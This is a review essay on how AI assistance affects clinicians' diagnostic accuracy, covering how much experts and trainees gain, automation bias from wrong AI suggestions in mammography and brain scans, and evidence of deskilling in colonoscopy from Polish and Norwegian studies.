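*Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 45 studies of clinicians using AI. Nine found that AI improved the performance of experts and non-experts by similar amounts, six found larger gains for non-experts, and two found larger gains for experts. Some studies defined experts by years of practice and others by level of training, which may explain part of the disagreement.

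Some studies find that AI helps less experienced doctors more. A typical one is a Singapore study, *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*. With AI, accuracy rose from 75.8% to 78.9% among junior residents (doctors training as radiologists), from 76.1% to 80.4% among senior residents and from 82.3% to 83.9% among consultants. The consultants' gain was not statistically significant. Even with AI, both groups of residents were less accurate than consultants without it. A meta-analysis, *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures*, found that junior clinicians using AI did worse than senior clinicians using it, after adjusting for the type of scan.

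### Does unassisted accuracy predict the gain?

*Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) studied 140 radiologists who read chest X-rays with and without AI. For each of 15 possible findings, such as a collapsed lung or an enlarged heart, the radiologists gave a probability from 0 to 100. Their error was the difference between this probability and the average estimate of a panel of experts, and their gain was the reduction in their average error with AI. Individual results ranged from 1.4 points better with AI to 1.3 points worse, and the average gain was close to zero.

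Years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools, whether considered separately or together, did not predict which radiologists gained from AI assistance. Their error without AI was not a reliable predictor either. Radiologists who did better without AI generally still did better with it.

To guard against regression to the mean, Yu and colleagues measured radiologists' unassisted error on one set of cases and their gain from AI on another. When they used the same cases for both, radiologists appeared to gain about a third of a point more for each extra point of unassisted error, and the relationship was highly significant. It was no longer significant with separate cases, which suggests that the first result was mostly chance.

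A later analysis of the same data is somewhat more favourable to weaker readers. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, included all 227 radiologists in the dataset and scored each answer as right or wrong. AI raised average accuracy only from 90.1% to 90.6%. Less accurate radiologists gained slightly more, but this relationship was not quite statistically significant.

The relationship became significant when Martin also accounted for calibration, or how closely a radiologist's average confidence matched their accuracy. Radiologists gained more if they were less accurate than others with the same calibration, or better calibrated than others with the same accuracy. The table shows the approximate gain in percentage points for radiologists one standard deviation above or below average on each trait, calculated from the published results.

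| | Poorly calibrated | Well calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Less accurate | +0.7 | +1.7 |
| More accurate | −0.7 | +0.3 |

More accurate radiologists also tended to be better calibrated. Martin's estimates imply a correlation of roughly 0.7. Weaker radiologists had more errors to correct but were often worse at knowing when they needed help, which helps explain why accuracy alone predicts so little about who benefits from AI.

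These effects are small and not very robust. Neither was significant when Martin looked only at 140 radiologists listed in the earlier study's replication files, and calibration did not significantly predict the gain when he measured it in another common way. However, an earlier experiment by Martin and others found the same pattern among online participants who judged whether people in photographs were over 21.

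### When the AI is wrong

The average effect in Yu and colleagues' study was near zero, but effects differed greatly between cases. The table groups the radiologists' assessments by how far the AI's probability was from the experts'. A negative number means the radiologists' error grew when they saw the AI's advice.

| AI's error, in points | Average gain for radiologists, in points |
|---|---|
| Under 20 | +0.7 |
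| 20–40 | −1.5 |
| 40–60 | −3.6 |
| 60–80 | −6.6 |
| Over 80 | −16.8 |

Advice that was close to right helped the radiologists a little, but badly wrong advice, such as a 95% probability for a finding that the experts put at 5%, made their estimates much worse. The bottom row has little effect on the average because it covers only 371 assessments, against 176,130 in the top row.

AI advice that underestimated a probability generally did less harm than advice that overestimated it by the same amount. The low advice often helped, probably because the radiologists' own estimates were too high in those cases and the advice offset their bias.

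### Experience and bad advice

Yu and colleagues did not report whether weaker radiologists lost more when the AI was wrong. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared readers by experience instead. In this study, 27 radiologists classified mammograms (breast X-rays) on a standard scale, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all right, which gave readers reason to trust the system. The researchers made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

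| Readers | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when it was wrong | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The last column is calculated for a set in which 30% of suggestions are wrong, as in the 40 mammograms. The three groups' scores were within three percentage points of each other when the suggestion was right, but almost 26 points apart when it was wrong. Anyone who accepted every suggestion would have scored 70%, and only the very experienced readers did as well as the supposed AI.

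Radiologists at all three experience levels did much worse when the AI's suggestions were wrong. According to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), the very experienced group averaged over 15 years' experience, and Thomas Dratsch, who led the study, was surprised that the suggestions affected even them.

The experiment probably exaggerates the danger in practice. A system that makes no mistakes in ten cases and then errs in 30% of the next 40 is unusually misleading. A review, *Augmentation or erosion*, also points out that the suggestions were simulated, so the experiment did not test a real AI product. It is also hard to say how much of the drop was due to over-reliance, because no unassisted readings were reported and readers could have misjudged some of those mammograms alone.

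*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a much smaller experiment that did include unassisted readings. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, bulges in weakened blood vessels, on brain scans with and without AI. On some scans, the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm. Without the AI, inexperienced and very experienced readers each rated 63% of these scans as unremarkable. With the AI's false alarms, the inexperienced readers rated 23% as unremarkable, while the very experienced readers stayed at 63%. Moderately experienced readers fell from 60% to 47%.

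Each group made only 30 of these readings in each condition, so the numbers are imprecise. But they suggest that people who perform equally well alone can differ greatly in how well they resist bad advice. A test of unassisted accuracy might not show who can safely work with a fallible AI.

Some of that resistance may come from specific training. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation in which misleading AI output nearly halved early-stage residents' accuracy on cancer cases. More advanced residents, who had completed a rotation in breast imaging, did about as well with misleading output as with correct output. They also had more general experience, so the rotation may not fully explain the difference.

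Inexperienced doctors may have both the most to gain from AI and the most to lose. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, a study of collapsed lungs, argues this by combining Dratsch and colleagues' result with a Taiwanese study in which the most junior readers improved most. But in its own experiment, emergency medicine specialists improved by 42.6 points on subtle cases, so experienced doctors can also gain a lot when the task is hard for them.

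### Rejecting good advice

Experienced doctors can also be too reluctant to accept AI advice. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed ear diseases from images, then saw an AI's diagnosis and could change their answer. When the AI disagreed with them, professors accepted its diagnosis 66% of the time, senior residents 84% and junior residents 80%. The professors rejected the AI's diagnosis in 26 cases, and their final answer was right in only 11 of them. Across all the clinicians, 96% of final diagnoses were right when they accepted the AI's advice, though the cases where they rejected it may have been harder.

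After seeing the AI's diagnosis, the clinicians corrected 384 of their errors and changed 46 correct answers to wrong ones. The AI had contradicted the clinician in only 13 of those 46 cases, so bad advice can explain few of them. Still, the published counts imply that clinicians abandoned at least 28% of the correct diagnoses that the AI contradicted. The AI contradicted at most 46 correct diagnoses in 1,300 assessments, so this weakness hardly affected the average.

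Doctors also reject a good deal of AI advice in everyday practice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) followed 389 radiologists at a large hospital system as they read 117,063 scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. In the first year with AI, they rejected 30% of the embolisms it flagged. They accepted the AI's negative results more readily than its positive ones, which could reduce false alarms but also make them more likely to overlook clots that the AI misses. The AI's effects on the radiologists' skill and their patients' health are not yet clear, and the researchers plan to study them next.

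### Specialists and general practitioners

The main analysis in *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones* (Groh, Badri and colleagues, 2024) compares 296 dermatologists with 350 primary-care doctors, who have much less training in skin disease. The doctors listed up to three diagnoses for each photograph before seeing an AI's suggestion. They could then make the suggestion their first choice, add it to the list or ignore it.

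| Share of answers right, eight main diseases | Dermatologists alone | Dermatologists with AI | Primary-care doctors alone | Primary-care doctors with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | 27% | 36% | 13% | 22% |
| Anywhere in the list | 37% | 60% | 17% | 47% |

Both groups improved their first choices by nine points, so the gap between them stayed at 14 points, although the primary-care doctors' relative gain was about twice as large. When the whole list was counted, the gap narrowed from 20 points to 13. Primary-care doctors were often willing to include the AI's suggestion in their list, but less willing to put it first.

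The AI was right 47% of the time, so both groups might have improved their first choices more by accepting every suggestion. The researchers also simulated a better system by correcting most of the AI's errors, which made it right 84% of the time. Primary-care doctors who used this system chose the right disease more often than unassisted dermatologists did.

Wrong suggestions did much less harm here than in the mammogram experiment. They lowered the accuracy of first choices by 1.2 points in both groups, which could be due to chance. These doctors gave their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, and they learned the right answer after each photograph, so they could see how often the AI failed. The task was also so hard that few of their initial diagnoses were correct, so wrong suggestions could not lower their accuracy much. When none of their own diagnoses was right, primary-care doctors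 made a wrong suggestion their first choice 14% of the time, and dermatologists did so 10% of the time.

Screen layout mattered about as much as the advice. The button that made the AI's suggestion a doctor's first choice was at the top for some doctors and at the bottom for others. When it was at the bottom, assisted first choices were 12 points less accurate among dermatologists and 7 points less accurate among primary-care doctors. Two studies of AI advice could therefore get different results mainly because of screen design rather than differences between the doctors.

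Without assistance, both primary-care doctors and dermatologists were less accurate on dark skin than on light skin. The AI was about equally accurate on both, but its advice widened the gap by five points among primary-care doctors. It did not significantly widen the gap among dermatologists. Since the primary-care doctors gained nine points on average, they must have improved on dark skin too, but less than on light skin. Groh and colleagues suggest that these doctors knew less about which diseases they could rule out on dark skin. If so, even an AI that is equally reliable for all patients can be less useful to doctors when they lack knowledge about a group of patients.

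### Unassisted colonoscopy in Poland

All these experiments treat a doctor's skill as fixed, but regular use of AI might change it. Researchers can test this in colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancer, and an AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. A common measure of skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

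*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in roughly the three months before and the three months after they introduced AI in late 2021. After the introduction, the AI was on or off depending on the date, so the same doctors worked both with and without it.

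The unassisted adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% in 795 examinations to 22.4% in 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower. The 19 doctors had almost 28 years' experience on average, and each had done over 2,000 colonoscopies.

Budzyń and colleagues suggest that regular AI use made doctors less motivated, focused and responsible when they worked without it. A change in attention is more plausible than a loss of knowledge, since doctors with decades of practice are unlikely to forget what an adenoma looks like within three months. They may have searched less actively after getting used to the AI's prompts.

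### Did AI cause the decline?

The patients may have changed as well. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, during the second period, and the centres used the spare capacity to see more people from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Patients from the waiting lists may have had fewer adenomas for reasons that age and sex did not capture, or the doctors may have been busier.

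The examinations with AI give some reason to suspect such a change. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, a lower rate than without AI a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which AI raised detection by 8.1 points, and a similar gain here would have brought the rate to about 36%. Either the later patients had fewer adenomas, this AI helped much less than others, or the doctors' own searching worsened enough to cancel the AI's benefit.

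Budzyń and colleagues draw a different lesson from these figures. If using AI makes doctors less careful when they work without it, randomised trials in which doctors alternate between using AI and not using it will exaggerate its benefit. In the second period, AI appears to have raised detection from 22.4% to 25.3%, but this was no better than the earlier rate of 28.4%.

Regression to the mean is a weaker objection. Detection fell most at the two centres that had started with the highest rates, as expected if those rates were partly luck. But it fell at all four centres, so luck could explain the fall only if it had raised the rate across the whole group before AI arrived. The number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) that doctors found did not fall, but it was too small to rule out a change.

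In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, advises caution in concluding that AI alone was responsible. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter that shares the study's title, accept the result but object to treating it simply as a loss of skill. They think doctors may have shifted their attention from spotting polyps to other parts of the job, such as exposing hidden areas of the bowel. In their published reply to critics, Budzyń and colleagues call their study hypothesis-generating and ask for better trials.

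### A Norwegian trial with AI removed

A later trial did not find the same decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The "inexperienced" doctors had done 100 to 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial, and the "experienced" ones had done more than 1,000. The table shows how often each group found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

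| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors found significantly more polyps with AI, while the experienced doctors did not. Neither group's detection rate was significantly different after the AI was removed. For the experienced doctors, the 95% confidence interval runs from 24% lower odds of finding a polyp to 12% higher. That makes a lasting decline as large as the Polish estimate unlikely, but a smaller one is still possible.

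The two studies also measured different things, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian ones had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline may disappear once doctors no longer have AI. The inexperienced group's first and last phases were about 17 months apart on average, so ordinary learning could have hidden some loss of skill.

The trial also gives reason not to treat experience as a measure of competence. Before AI, the inexperienced doctors found polyps more often than the experienced ones. They may have searched more carefully or overestimated polyp size, and their patients differed from those of the experienced doctors. Among the experienced doctors, individual detection rates before AI ranged from 12% to 37%. All seven inexperienced doctors did better with AI, but the two with the lowest starting rates gained only about 1 and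 5 percentage points, while three others gained more than 10. These figures are rough because each doctor did only about 100 examinations in each phase, but they don't suggest that the weakest doctors gained most.

### If assistance weakens the ability to check it

A loss of unassisted skill would matter even if doctors always had AI, because they need that skill to find what the AI misses. Suppose an AI misses 10 of every 100 polyps, and a doctor searching independently finds 7 of those 10. Together they miss 3. If the doctor's own detection falls by a fifth, about as much as the detection rate fell in Poland, the doctor finds an average of only 5.6 of the 10, and together they miss 4.4.

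The number of missed polyps has then risen by almost half, but the share that the doctor and AI find together has dropped only from 97% to 95.6%. A hospital that tracked only assisted results could easily overlook the change. If a new version of the AI missed 5 polyps instead of 10, the pair would miss 2.2, and their results would look better than ever even though the doctor had become worse at catching what the AI misses.

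Trainees risk never acquiring the skill. In the same set of letters as van de Sande and colleagues, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov warn that doctors may learn to look for the AI's markings instead of polyps. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved a shorter distance across the image when AI was on.

Some evidence suggests that training with AI need not have this effect. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reviewed the later work of six endoscopists and concluded that learning with AI had improved it. Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study in which unassisted detection did not decline after AI was introduced. Doctors with high detection rates improved faster, while those with low rates showed no significant change. AI may have widened this gap in unassisted skill, but three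 years of ordinary practice could also have done so.

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals measure performance with and without AI separately and schedule regular practice with the AI switched off. If AI does improve detection, switching it off during real examinations makes doctors more likely to miss something. Simulated cases avoid this risk. AI errors may also be too rare in ordinary work to measure how well a particular doctor catches them, but simulated cases can include them deliberately.
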